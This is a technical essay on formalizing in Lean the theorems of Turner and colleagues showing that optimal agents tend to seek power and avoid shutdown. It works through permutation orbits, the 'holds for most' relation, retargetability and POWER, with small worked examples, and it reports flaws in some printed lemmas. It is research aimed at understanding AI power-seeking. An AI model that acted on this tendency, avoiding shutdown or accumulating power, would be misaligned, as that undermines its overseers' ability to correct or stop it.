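The library defines an MDP and a type of histories, Hist, whose members alternate between states and actions and end with a state. With S states and A actions, there are S · (S · A)^t histories with t actions. The On/Off machine has 2 · 4³ = 128 histories with three actions, including those with probability 0. MDPLib numbers the histories explicitly, but in November 2026 its documentation said the proof that this numbering is a one-to-one correspondence was incomplete. Lean lets an author leave such a gap with the keyword "sorry", which triggers a warning. The command "#print axioms" shows whether a later theorem depends on such a gap.

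In November 2026, MDPLib's documentation listed no policies, value functions or optimality theorem. The group has aimed to prove such a theorem. The description of formalproofs' earlier repository, *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean*, is "A lean proof that stationary policies can be optimal".

MDPLib has one lemma, Findist.expect_comp_perm, that is directly relevant to the power theorems. It proves that the expectation of a random variable does not change when its probabilities and values are permuted in the same way. Multiplying a policy's discounted visits to each state by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1, so the lemma applies to an MDP with any number of states, with the set of states as the sample space. For the machine that always presses stop, starting from On with γ = ½, the 4/3 visits to On and 2/3 visits to Off become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The expected reward is then 2/3 ·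 1 + 1/3 · 2 = 4/3, which is (1 − γ) times the value 8/3. Exchanging On and Off in both the probabilities and the rewards gives 1/3 · 2 + 2/3 · 1, which is also 4/3.

### Zhang's reinforcement learning library

Zhang's project, about 10,000 lines long, proves that two learning algorithms converge almost surely, that is, with probability 1. The first, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the agent changes one entry:

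new q(s, a) = q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max over b of q(s′, b) − q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α is a step size that shrinks over time. If all entries of the table start at 0 and α is ½, a machine that presses stop in state On and receives a reward of 1 changes q(On, stop) to ½. The second algorithm, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state.

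The power theorems are about policies that are already optimal, so they do not need the convergence proofs, but some of the underlying definitions would be useful. StochasticVec means that a vector is a probability distribution, and RowStochastic means that every row of a matrix is one. A policy's transition matrix P satisfies RowStochastic, and the policy's discounted visits from a state are the corresponding row of I + γP + γ²P² + …. Zhang arranged the files to mirror Mathlib's so that parts can move there easily.

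The theorems about stationary distributions are harder to reuse. Zhang proves that a chain has exactly one stationary distribution if it is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that every state can lead to every other, and this condition fails whenever an agent can shut down and stay shut down. A weaker theorem shows that at least one stationary distribution exists without these conditions. Under the policy that always runs, the machine stays wherever it starts, so every mixture of On and Off is stationary. A theorem about long-run behaviour needs the mixture that results from the starting state, here all On or all Off, and the weaker theorem does not identify it.

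Zhang's version of the Bellman optimality operator acts on tables of state-action values:

(𝓣q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · max over b of q(s′, b)

Its fixed point for the machine is q(On, run) = 7/3, q(On, stop) = 8/3, and 4 for both actions at Off. This form is convenient for theorems about which actions are optimal, because a state's optimal actions are the ones with the largest entry in its row.

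The project also gives an idea of how much work measure theory takes. At one point Zhang needed the expected value of a function of a future state, given everything up to the present. For a finite chain, one multiplies the right power of the transition matrix by the vector of the function's values. Proving this in Lean took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, by its integrals over measurable sets, and its construction of the trajectory measure lets each step depend on the entire past. Zhang had to connect both to matrix powers. Defining discounted visits by matrix powers from the start avoids this work.

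### Bellman operators in TorchLean and a missing proof

TorchLean's simplest MDPs have finitely many states and deterministic transitions. The next layer, in *Finite Stochastic Discounted MDPs*, adds random transitions without using measure theory. The most general layer, in *Measure-Theoretic Discounted MDPs (Markov Kernels)*, uses two separate records. `MDP` contains the transitions, rewards and discount rate γ, and `Valid` contains the requirements that the transition kernel is Markov, that the rewards are measurable and that 0 ≤ γ < 1. This lets a formalizer write down an example before proving anything about it, but a definition that mentions only `MDP` also applies when γ is 1 or greater.

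This layer defines a Bellman operator for a given policy and a Bellman optimality operator, both of which act on any value function v. The expected value of the next state is an integral, which Mathlib sets to 0 if v is not integrable, so the operator would then return only the immediate reward. TorchLean's proofs that the operators are contractions are for bounded value functions, and a bounded v is always integrable here if it is also measurable. The optimality operator requires a finite, non-empty set of actions, so its maximum always exists.

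The general layer does not define the expected discounted reward of a policy, so it does not show that the fixed point of the optimality operator 𝓛 is the best achievable value. Proving this for finite MDPs and policies with one fixed action per state takes less work than the Isabelle proof, which covers all policies. If W is the value function of such a policy, then W ≤ 𝓛W, because 𝓛 uses the best action in each state instead of the policy's action. Since 𝓛 preserves inequalities, W ≤ 𝓛W ≤ 𝓛𝓛W ≤ …. This sequence converges to the fixed point, so the policy's value cannot exceed it. For example, with γ = ½ and the policy that always runs, the values at On are 2, 2.5, 2.625, …, rising towards 8/3. As in the Isabelle proof, a policy that picks a maximizing action in every state attains the fixed point.

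*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves in the proof assistant Coq that value iteration and policy iteration converge to the best policy among those that do not depend on time. The proof uses finitely supported distributions and a proof rule derived from Banach's fixed-point theorem. A Lean proof could follow the same route, since Mathlib has Banach's theorem. Extending it to policies with memory would also require a Lean version of the substitution argument that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used in Isabelle.

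### Finite sums or integrals

MDPLib's developers give three reasons for not using Mathlib's measure-theoretic probability: Lean cannot compute with it, it supports only real and extended non-negative real numbers, and it lacks quantiles. These are good reasons for a library of verified algorithms. They also apply to the environment in the power theorems, which has finitely many states, actions and policies with one action per state.

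The distribution over reward functions is different. Suppose the machine's two rewards, R(On) and R(Off), are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = ½. Always running is worth 2R(On) from On, and always pressing stop is worth 4/3 · R(On) + 2/3 · R(Off). The larger of the two is

4/3 · R(On) + 2/3 · max(R(On), R(Off)).

R(On) averages ½, and the maximum of two independent uniform numbers averages 2/3, so the average optimal value at On is 2/3 + 4/9 = 10/9. MDPLib's Findist cannot express this calculation because there are infinitely many possible reward functions and each has probability 0.

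Replacing the uniform distribution with a finite one changes the results. If each reward is 0 or 1 with probability ½, the maximum averages ¾, and the average optimal value at On becomes 7/6. The two rewards are also equal half the time, which makes both actions at On optimal. This matters for any theorem about the probability that an action is optimal, because ties have probability 0 under the uniform distribution. A theorem proved only for finite distributions would be weaker than the published one and would not cover the uniform distribution, one of the most natural examples.

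A formalization can use both styles. For each fixed reward function R, finite sums of real numbers define the value of every policy, and the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such values. Only the average over R needs a Mathlib measure and an integral. If a proof has to treat one of MDPLib's finite distributions as a Mathlib measure, it can use a weighted sum of point masses, and integrating against that measure gives the original finite sum.

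A formalizer could even keep the exact calculations by defining the value of a fixed policy as the solution of its Bellman equation, v = r + γPv. This is a finite system of linear equations, and it has exactly one solution in any ordered field when 0 ≤ γ < 1. To see this, suppose two solutions differ, and let c be their greatest absolute difference in any state. The equation makes every difference at most γc, which is less than c, a contradiction. So there is at most one solution, and a square linear system with at most one solution has exactly one. An infinite discounted sum does not make sense in every ordered field, because some ordered fields contain positive numbers smaller than every power of ½, and in those the powers of ½ do not converge to 0. With the Bellman definition, Lean could calculate 8/3 and 4 for the On/Off machine using rational numbers, and the formalizer could use the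 same definition with real numbers to prove theorems about distributions over rewards.

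## Permuting the states and counting the results

The power theorems are about "most" reward functions, a term that needs a definition because there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues define it by comparing each reward function with the versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states. If "most" meant a probability above ½ under a chosen distribution over reward functions, the answer would depend on the distribution, and some distributions favour shutdown. Their comparison involves no transitions, policies or discount rates, so a formalizer can write and test this part before choosing a definition of an MDP.

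### Six ways to assign three rewards

Suppose an agent must end up in one of three states, Off, Left or Right, where Off means shutdown. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these states, one to each, in six ways.

| Off | Left | Right | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Left |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

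Off is best in two of the six assignments. Any three distinct rewards give the same count, because the largest is assigned to Off in a third of the assignments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses these rewards for the video game Pac-Man, where the player is eaten by a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple.

When a permutation φ of the states is applied to a reward vector r, the reward of each state s moves to φ(s). The orbit of r is the set of all vectors that permuting r can produce, so the table lists the orbit of (10, 5, 0). An orbit can have fewer members than there are permutations. The orbit of (10, 0, 0) has only three members, because exchanging the two zeros leaves the vector unchanged.

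Turner and colleagues state their theorems for distributions over reward functions. The image of a distribution D under φ, written φ·D, is the distribution of φ·r when r is drawn from D. A single reward function r corresponds to the distribution that always yields r. If the reward at Off is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other two rewards are always 0, the orbit of this distribution has three members, one for each state that could receive the random reward.

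Now let f and g be functions that assign a real number to each distribution, and let 𝔇 be a set of distributions. The inequality f ≥ g holds for most distributions in 𝔇 if, for every D in 𝔇,

(number of E in the orbit of D with f(E) > g(E)) ≥ (number of E in the orbit of D with f(E) < g(E)).

For the table, let f be the probability that Left or Right has the highest reward and g the probability that Off does. Then f is larger for four members of the orbit and g is larger for two, so the condition holds because 4 ≥ 2.

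### The definitions in Lean

In slightly simplified Lean, with S for the type of states, the definitions are:

```
permReward φ r  :=  fun s => r (φ⁻¹ s)
permDist φ D    :=  D.map (permReward φ)
orbit D         :=  { permDist φ D | φ : Perm S }
HoldsForMost 𝔇 f g  :=  ∀ D ∈ 𝔇,
    #{E ∈ orbit D | f E < g E} ≤ #{E ∈ orbit D | f E > g E}
```

Mathlib supplies almost everything needed here. Its arrowAction is the general form of permReward, but the formalizer has to enable it explicitly. The map operation returns the zero measure as a placeholder if the function is not measurable, but permReward φ is measurable because it only rearranges coordinates. If D has type ProbabilityMeasure, map requires a proof of measurability as an argument. In Isabelle, distr replaces map, and the other definitions are equally short.

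The counts in the last definition can also take a placeholder value. Mathlib's Set.ncard returns the size of a finite set and 0 for an infinite one. With finitely many states there are finitely many permutations, so every orbit is finite and the count is correct. If someone extended the definition to infinitely many states, an infinite set of exceptions could count as 0. Set.encard avoids this by returning ∞ for infinite sets.

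A formalizer can count permutations instead of distributions. Each member of D's orbit comes from the same number of permutations, which is the number that leave D unchanged, so counting permutations multiplies both sides of the inequality by that number. For the vector (10, 0, 0), Off is best in one of the three members of the orbit and under two of the six permutations. Permutations are easier to count in Lean because Perm S is a finite type whose members Lean can list, while an orbit is a set of measures. It would still be wise to state the theorems with the published definition, so that readers can compare them with the paper, and to prove the two versions equivalent.

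### Why the definition contains an inverse

After φ moves the rewards, state s has the reward that was at φ⁻¹(s). Turner and colleagues express this with a matrix that has a 1 in row i and column j when i = φ(j), and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the reward vector r by this matrix puts r(φ⁻¹(i)) in row i.

The inverse also makes the definition a left group action, which means that applying ψ and then φ has the same effect as applying the product φψ once. The product sends s to φ(ψ(s)), and its inverse is ψ⁻¹φ⁻¹, so

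(φψ)·r = r ∘ ψ⁻¹ ∘ φ⁻¹ = (ψ·r) ∘ φ⁻¹ = φ·(ψ·r).

Leaving out the inverse reverses the order in which the permutations are applied. Let ψ exchange Left and Right, let φ exchange Off and Left, and start from (10, 5, 0). Applying ψ gives (10, 0, 5), and then applying φ gives (0, 10, 5). The product φψ sends Off to Left, Left to Right and Right to Off. Applying φψ in one step gives the same result under the rule with the inverse, but the rule r ∘ φψ gives (5, 0, 10). Lean would expose this mistake if the formalizer tried to register the rule as a group action, because Mathlib requires a proof of the law, but not if the rule were just a plain definition.

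The mistake would not affect the definition of "holds for most", because when φ runs through all permutations, so does φ⁻¹, and both rules produce the same orbits. The rules could differ in a theorem that names a particular φ, but Turner and colleagues' main conditions require an involution, a permutation that is its own inverse, such as an exchange of two states. Both rules give the same result for involutions.

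### What "most" allows

Turner and colleagues write this relation as ≥ with a subscript, which suggests properties that the relation lacks. The relation ignores ties, so it holds when all rewards are equal and the count is 0 against 0. It can also hold in both directions between different functions. With two states, for example, On has the larger reward in half of the orbit of (1, 0), and Off has it in the other half. To express a real preference, Turner and colleagues add to several theorems the claim that the reverse relation does not hold. This claim requires only one distribution in 𝔇 whose orbit splits unevenly in the right direction. No theorem could give a strict majority in every orbit, because the orbit of a constant reward function is always a tie.

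The relation is not transitive either. Suppose an orbit has three members, on which f takes the values (3, 1, 2), g takes (2, 3, 1), and h takes (1, 2, 3). Then f is greater than g on two members, g is greater than h on two, and h is greater than f on two. This is the paradox of majority voting, and Turner and colleagues describe the members of an orbit as voting. Lean users often prove inequalities by chaining them in a "calc" block, which works only for relations with a proof of transitivity, so they could not chain two "most" statements this way.

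A proof could chain a "most" statement with ordinary inequalities. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if f₁ ≥ f₂ holds for most, f₀ ≥ f₁ everywhere, and f₂ ≥ f₃ everywhere, then f₀ ≥ f₃ holds for most. One line of their proof swaps f₀ and f₁. The correct line is f₁ ≤ f₀ < f₃ ≤ f₂, which shows that f₂ > f₁ wherever f₃ > f₀. Lean would reject the printed line, but correcting it takes seconds.

The definition also gives every member of an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Proving that Off is best in two of six assignments therefore does not prove that a designer's reward function makes Off best with probability 1/3.

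### The counting lemma

To prove a "most" statement, Turner and colleagues look for one permutation that reverses every unfavourable case. Their Lemma E.16 turns such a permutation into an inequality between counts. With the hypothesis that it needs, the lemma is:

Let 𝔇 be closed under permutation, meaning that φ·D is in 𝔇 for every D in 𝔇 and every permutation φ. Suppose there is a permutation φ such that, for every D in 𝔇, f(D) < g(D) implies f(φ·D) > g(φ·D). Then f(D) ≥ g(D) for most distributions D in 𝔇.

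For the proof, fix D in 𝔇. Let L be the set of members of the orbit of D with f < g, and let W be the set of those with f > g.

1. Every E in L has the form ψ·D for some permutation ψ, so E is in 𝔇 because 𝔇 is closed under permutation.
2. The assumption on φ therefore applies to E and gives f(φ·E) > g(φ·E). Since φ·E = (φψ)·D, it is also in the orbit of D, and so it belongs to W.
3. Different members of L have different images, because applying φ⁻¹ recovers E from φ·E.
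4. So φ maps L into W without collisions, and W has at least as many members as L.

The printed proof justifies the third step differently, by stating that φ is not in a stabilizer, the set of permutations that leave something unchanged. This claim is unnecessary because every permutation acts injectively, a fact Mathlib has for all group actions. The claim can also be false. If f ≥ g throughout 𝔇, the identity permutation satisfies the lemma's assumption, and it leaves everything unchanged.

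Checking the assumption on φ usually takes a short chain of inequalities. In the three-state example, let φ exchange Off and Left. Write P(Off; E) for the probability that Off has the highest reward when the reward vector is drawn from E, and likewise for other sets of states. If P(Off; E) > P(Left or Right; E), then

P(Left or Right; φ·E) ≥ P(Left; φ·E) = P(Off; E) > P(Left or Right; E) ≥ P(Left; E) = P(Off; φ·E).

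The two equalities hold because φ exchanges the rewards of Off and Left, and the two weak inequalities hold because adding Right to the set can't lower the probability. The strict inequality is the assumption. The lemma then gives the "most" statement for every distribution over three rewards, including those with correlated or unequally distributed rewards.

### The missing hypothesis

Lemma E.16 is false as Turner and colleagues print it, because it allows 𝔇 to be any set of distributions. The following counterexample comes from an independent check; they do not report it. Take two states, On and Off, and let D be the distribution that always gives On reward 1 and Off reward 0. Let 𝔇 contain only D. Let f be 0 for every distribution, and let g(E) be the expected reward at Off under E.

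At D, both f and g are 0. The condition "f(D) < g(D) implies f(φ·D) > g(φ·D)" is true for every φ because f(D) < g(D) is false. The orbit of D also contains the swapped distribution, which always gives Off reward 1, and there f is 0 and g is 1. So f > g on no members of the orbit and f < g on one, and the conclusion fails because it would require 0 ≥ 1.

The printed proof fails at the claim that φ maps L into W. The assumption on φ covers only distributions in 𝔇, but L can contain distributions outside 𝔇. Someone proving the lemma in Lean would have no way to show at this step that a member of L is in 𝔇.

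The error does not affect the theorems that rely on the lemma. The proof about POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of a state's power, applies the lemma to the set of all distributions with bounded support. This set is closed under permutation because permuting coordinates keeps the support bounded. The proof about the probability that an action is optimal uses the set of all distributions, which is also closed under permutation. A related lemma about limits states the closure condition explicitly.

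The doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds the missing condition to the definition of "holds for most", which now applies only to sets closed under permutation. The wording of the lemma and its proof doesn't change. This works on paper, but in Lean the formalizer has to state the condition explicitly, either by adding closure as a hypothesis of the lemma or by defining a type whose members are sets of distributions together with proofs that they are closed.

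Another possible repair is to count only the members of the orbit that lie in 𝔇 and to assume that φ·D is in 𝔇 whenever f(D) < g(D). The first change makes the count in the counterexample 0 against 0, so the conclusion holds there. Without the second change, the lemma can still fail. If f(D) < g(D) and the inequality is reversed at φ·D, the lemma's assumption holds for 𝔇 = {D}, but the count inside 𝔇 is 0 in favour and 1 against. Turner and Tadepalli make both changes in their general theorem.

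### Distributions that no permutation changes

A distribution D over reward functions is exchangeable if φ·D = D for every permutation φ. For example, D is exchangeable if the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. The orbit of an exchangeable distribution has only one member, so such distributions are useful for disproving "most" statements. If D is exchangeable and f(D) < g(D), its orbit has no members with f > g and one with f < g, so f ≥ g does not hold for most distributions in any set that contains D. Turner and colleagues use independent, identically distributed rewards to prove that their reverse relations fail. In the three-state example with independent uniform rewards, Off is best with probability 1/3 and another state is best with probability 2/3, so the claim that Off is at least as likely to be best does not hold for most distributions.

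Once permDist is defined, exchangeability can be defined in one line. A formal proof that independent, identically distributed rewards are exchangeable can use Mathlib's lemma measurePreserving_piCongrLeft, which is about relabelling the coordinates of a product measure. When all the factors are the same distribution, relabelling them leaves the product unchanged.

*Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* lists MDPLib's lemma about permuting an expectation and a counterpart for probabilities. For a distribution over reward functions, each sample point is a whole reward vector, and φ permutes the coordinates within it. If the sample space is a finite set of vectors closed under these permutations, such as the six rows of the table, φ also permutes the sample points, and the lemmas apply. The documentation lists no definition of an orbit or of a permuted reward function.

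Exchangeability has a large literature in probability theory, so a formalizer should search for Lean and Isabelle versions of its results before writing new lemmas. The most famous result, de Finetti's theorem, would be of little direct use. It shows that every exchangeable infinite sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences, but this can fail with finitely many states. Suppose a fair coin decides whether On or Off receives reward 1, and the other state receives 0. These rewards are exchangeable, but they are not a mixture of independent, identically distributed rewards, because any such mixture that sometimes gives reward 1 to one state must sometimes give it to both. A formalization of the theorem would still be worth finding for its definition of exchangeability and its basic lemmas about permuted coordinates.

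### Retargetable decision-makers

In the three-state example, the counting lemma shows only that Off is best in no more than half of the decided cases, although the true count is 4 to 2 against Off. The lemma exchanges only Off with Left, and exchanging Off with Right would account for the other two favourable cases. Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem that combines several permutations and also covers agents that don't choose the best outcome.

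The theorem starts with a set Θ of parameters inside a larger set on which permutations act. A parameter might be a reward function or any other setting that affects a decision. For two sets of outcomes, A and B, f_A(θ) and f_B(θ) are usually the probabilities that the agent brings about an outcome in A and in B, respectively. The theorem uses no properties of probabilities, so f_A and f_B can be any real-valued functions. The orbit of θ inside Θ consists of the permuted versions of θ that belong to Θ.

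For a whole number n ≥ 1, the decision procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, there are permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that satisfy three conditions. Let L be the set of members x of the orbit of θ inside Θ with f_A(x) > f_B(x). For every x in L:

- each φᵢ·x is in Θ;
- each φᵢ·x reverses the inequality, so f_A(φᵢ·x) < f_B(φᵢ·x);
- if i and j are different, φᵢ·x is different from φⱼ·y for every y in L.

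By the theorem, the orbit of every θ in Θ has at least n times as many members with f_B > f_A as with f_A > f_B. The proof extends the counting argument. Each φᵢ maps L one-to-one into the set where f_B > f_A, and by the third condition the n images do not overlap. That set therefore has at least n times as many members as L.

For the table, A contains Off and B contains Left and Right. L consists of (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Exchanging Off with Left turns these into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and exchanging Off with Right gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). The four results are all different, so n = 2, and the theorem gives the exact ratio.

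The third condition is necessary. Suppose an agent chooses Off for (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and Left for the other three assignments. Exchanging Off with either Left or Right turns each of the first three assignments into one of the other three, so both exchanges reverse every unfavourable case. But the count is 3 to 3, not 2 to 1, because the results of the two exchanges overlap. For example, exchanging Off with Left turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0), and exchanging Off with Right turns (0, 10, 5) into the same assignment. Turner and Tadepalli include a table with the same pattern.

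The order of the quantifiers matters just as much. The permutations may depend on θ, but they must work for every member of L at once. The paper's introduction describes retargetability more loosely, saying that every configuration that does not lead to power-seeking has several reconfigurations that do. If an agent chose Off for four of the six assignments and Left for two, each of the four could be rearranged into either of the two. This would fit the loose description even though the agent chose Off more often. Turner and Tadepalli's formal definition excludes this case, so anyone translating the paper into Lean should work from that definition.

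The theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit inside Θ satisfies f_B ≥ f_A, which includes ties. For example, suppose an agent picks at random among all outcomes with a reward of at least 3. In the two assignments where Off has reward 0, it never picks Off, so B is more likely than A. In the other four, it picks Off with probability ½, so A and B are tied. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption for this example that B is strictly more likely in two-thirds of the assignments, but by their own numbers this is true in only one-third. The theorem still holds because B is more likely in two assignments and A in none.

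Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-fold result for many decision rules, including minimizing expected utility, choosing outcomes with probabilities that increase with utility, and drawing a few outcomes at random and taking the best. More generally, it holds for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the permutations involved leave the full set of options unchanged. Each copy is the image of A under an involution φᵢ, which must leave the other copies unchanged. By this definition, every set contains any number of copies of itself, because every φᵢ can be the identity permutation. Turner and Tadepalli note this in a footnote and explain that it is harmless. But a formalizer who tested the definition by trying to prove that a one-element set contains only one copy of itself would fail.

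The ratios become extreme with large sets. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli compare the screens that a player can reach after 1,000 steps without leaving the first room with those that require leaving it. For an agent that picks the final screen with the highest reward, n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If 1,000 screens required leaving and 30 didn't, n would be 33, and leaving would be at least as good as staying for at least 33/34 of every orbit.

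### A theorem without an MDP

This may be the easiest theorem on power-seeking to state in a proof assistant. In slightly simplified Lean, with G for a finite group that acts on a type X, the statement is:

```
inOrbit θ  :=  {x ∈ Θ | x ∈ MulAction.orbit G θ}
L θ        :=  {x ∈ inOrbit θ | fB x < fA x}
W θ        :=  {x ∈ inOrbit θ | fA x < fB x}

theorem retarget
  (h : ∀ θ ∈ Θ, ∃ φ : Fin n → G, ∀ x ∈ L θ,
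     (∀ i, φ i • x ∈ Θ ∧ fA (φ i • x) < fB (φ i • x)) ∧
     (∀ i j, i ≠ j → ∀ y ∈ L θ, φ i • x ≠ φ j • y)) :
  ∀ θ ∈ Θ, n * #(L θ) ≤ #(W θ)
```

Everything in the statement is in Mathlib or takes one line to define. The proof uses only the laws of a group action, so the group need not consist of permutations. There are no measures, integrals or limits, so the only possible placeholder value is the size of an infinite set, which doesn't arise because a finite group has finite orbits. The proof needs little more than the size of a union of disjoint sets. The case n = 1, with Θ closed under the group, covers the repaired counting lemma, so a formalizer could prove that lemma as a corollary. Turner and Tadepalli's printed proof of this case cites a later lemma with extra hypotheses when it should cite the theorem.

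The paper defines f_A and f_B only on Θ, while the Lean version defines them on all of X. If their domain in Lean were Θ, fA (φ i • x) would require a proof that φ i • x is in Θ. The formalizer would then have to put the membership condition before the inequality condition, reversing the paper's order.

The statement is short because most of its content is in the hypothesis h. To apply the theorem to a particular agent, someone has to define the agent's decision procedure and prove that it is retargetable, and the definition and the proof can each be much longer than the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli note that even for simple rules, most of the proof's length goes into showing that the functions are measurable, which they need for distributions over utility functions. A formalizer can postpone this work by taking Θ to be a set of individual utility functions.

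The hypothesis is harder to establish for trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli argue informally that better learning algorithms are more retargetable because they explore more of the environment. For example, DQN never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the reward functions they consider, so permuting the rewards could not make it leave. In Lean, one could represent training as an unspecified function from reward functions to outcome probabilities and assume that it is retargetable. Proving that an actual algorithm is retargetable would require formal models of the algorithm and the game.

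## States with more options have more POWER

Turner and colleagues first use the counting lemma to compare two states of an environment. Their Proposition 6.6 gives a condition under which an agent has at least as much power in state s as in state s′ for most distributions over reward functions. Roughly, everything worth doing from s′ must have a counterpart that the agent can do from s. To state this exactly, we must define what an agent can do from a state, what is worth doing, what a counterpart is, and what power is.

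### Visit distribution functions

Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do by its discounted expected visits to each state. A policy π and a starting state s determine a visit distribution function f, whose value at a discount rate γ is the vector of these visits:

f(γ) = sum over n ≥ 0 of γⁿ · (distribution of the state after n steps)

The set F(s) contains these functions for all policies that fix one action per state, so it is finite. The value of a policy is the dot product f(γ)·r, where r is the reward vector. For a fixed γ, finding the best policy from s therefore means finding the vector in a finite list that has the largest dot product with r.

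Their example environment includes these five states, renamed here:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Off | Off |
| Left | Left, Left′ |
| Left′ | Left |
| Right | Right, Right′ |
| Right′ | Right, Right′ |

There is one visit distribution function from Off, two from Left, and three from Right. The last column of the next table leaves out the visit at step 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. At γ = ½, the rescaling factor is 1.

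| Start | Behaviour | Visits at γ = ½ | Visits after step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | stay | 2 Off | 1 Off |
| Left | stay | 2 Left | 1 Left |
| Left | alternate | 4/3 Left, 2/3 Left′ | 1/3 Left, 2/3 Left′ |
| Right | stay | 2 Right | 1 Right |
| Right | alternate | 4/3 Right, 2/3 Right′ | 1/3 Right, 2/3 Right′ |
| Right | move and stay | 1 Right, 1 Right′ | 1 Right′ |

From Right, alternating with Right′ is never strictly best. If Right has the larger reward, staying there is at least as good. Otherwise, moving to Right′ and staying there is at least as good. From Left, alternating can be strictly best because the agent cannot stay in Left′.

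### Non-domination and an empty maximum

A function f in F(s) is non-dominated if it is strictly best for at least one reward vector r and one γ strictly between 0 and 1. The set of these functions, F_nd(s), contains both functions from Left but only "stay" and "move and stay" from Right. Turner and colleagues point out that Regan and Boutilier (2010) used "non-dominated" differently, for any function that is optimal for some reward function in a given set. Under that definition, if the set includes a constant reward function, every visit distribution function is non-dominated, because all of them tie.

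The printed formula requires f(γ)·r to exceed the maximum of f′(γ)·r over the other functions f′. From Off there are no other functions, so the maximum is over an empty set. Readers of the printed formula take the condition to be true in this case. Lean gives the supremum of an empty set the placeholder value 0, so the condition becomes f(γ)·r > 0. For every visit distribution function f, some r satisfies this, because f(γ) is never the zero vector.

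However, the proofs apply the same definition to arbitrary finite sets of vectors, and it fails for the set that contains only the zero vector. Since 0·r > 0 is false for every r, that set would have no non-dominated member. This contradicts Lemma E.10, by which every non-empty finite set has a non-dominated member that attains the maximum. In Isabelle, the maximum of an empty set is an unspecified number, so nobody could prove or refute the lemma for this set. This objection and the counterexamples to Lemmas E.20 and E.22 below come from an independent check of the paper's latest version.

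The remedy is to write "for all others" instead of a maximum:

x is non-dominated in X if, for some r, x′·r < x·r for every x′ in X other than x.

Turner and colleagues' explanation below the formula has this form. Lean users have a second reason to prefer this form, because Lean expands the supremum over x in X of a real expression into two nested suprema, and the inner one is 0 whenever x is not in X. If every reward is −1, the best value from Off at γ = ½ is −2, but this notation would give 0. Mathlib's maximum over a finite set, which requires a proof that the set is non-empty, gives −2.

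### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which suggests averaging the optimal value V*(s) over a distribution D of reward functions. The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward at s itself, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over r of [ V*(s) − r(s) ]

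POWER is the average, over r, of the largest dot product between r and one of the vectors in the last column of the table above. Suppose that the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that γ = ½.

- From Off, the only vector gives r(Off), so POWER is 1/2.
- From Left, the larger of r(Left) and 1/3 · r(Left) + 2/3 · r(Left′) is 1/3 · r(Left) + 2/3 · max(r(Left), r(Left′)). Its average is 1/6 + 4/9 = 11/18, or about 0.61.
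- From Right, the agent gets the larger of r(Right) and r(Right′), which averages 2/3, or about 0.67.

The On state of the On/Off machine also has POWER 11/18. Its average optimal value was 10/9, and subtracting the average immediate reward of 1/2 leaves 11/18.

A formalizer can test a definition of POWER against two small propositions in the paper. By Proposition 5.4, POWER is at most the average of the largest reward anywhere in the environment, which is 5/6 for five independent uniform rewards. By Proposition 5.5, if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty and all rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). Left and Left′ are such a pair. At γ = ½, Left′ has POWER 5/9, so the difference is 1/18, well below the bound of 1/2. An appendix to Turner's thesis has about 30 pages of further results on visit distributions, some of which could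 also serve as tests.

POWER assumes an agent that always finds the best policy, which can be misleading, as an example from Turner and colleagues shows. A state offers 10^(10^10) actions. One leads to a first final state, another to a second, and all the rest to a third. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the state's POWER is close to 3/4, the average of the largest of three rewards. An agent that tries actions at random would almost never find the two rare ones, so it would average only about 1/2. It would do better in a state with a lower POWER of 2/3, where half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another.

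They therefore also define a version of POWER in which a function pol takes the reward function and discount rate and returns the policy that the agent would use. The definition allows any such function, but an irregular enough one would make the agent's value a non-measurable function of the rewards. In a proof assistant, the integral in the definition would then be the placeholder 0. A formal version should assume that the agent's value is a measurable function of the rewards.

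### The proposition

A permutation φ of the states acts on a visit distribution function by relabelling the states. F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′) if some involution φ turns every function in F_nd(s′) into a function in F(s). Proposition 6.6 has two parts.

- If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′) via φ, then for every γ from 0 to 1, POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most distributions with bounded support.
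- If F_nd(s) also contains a function that is not in the copy, then for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the reverse inequality does not hold for most of these distributions.

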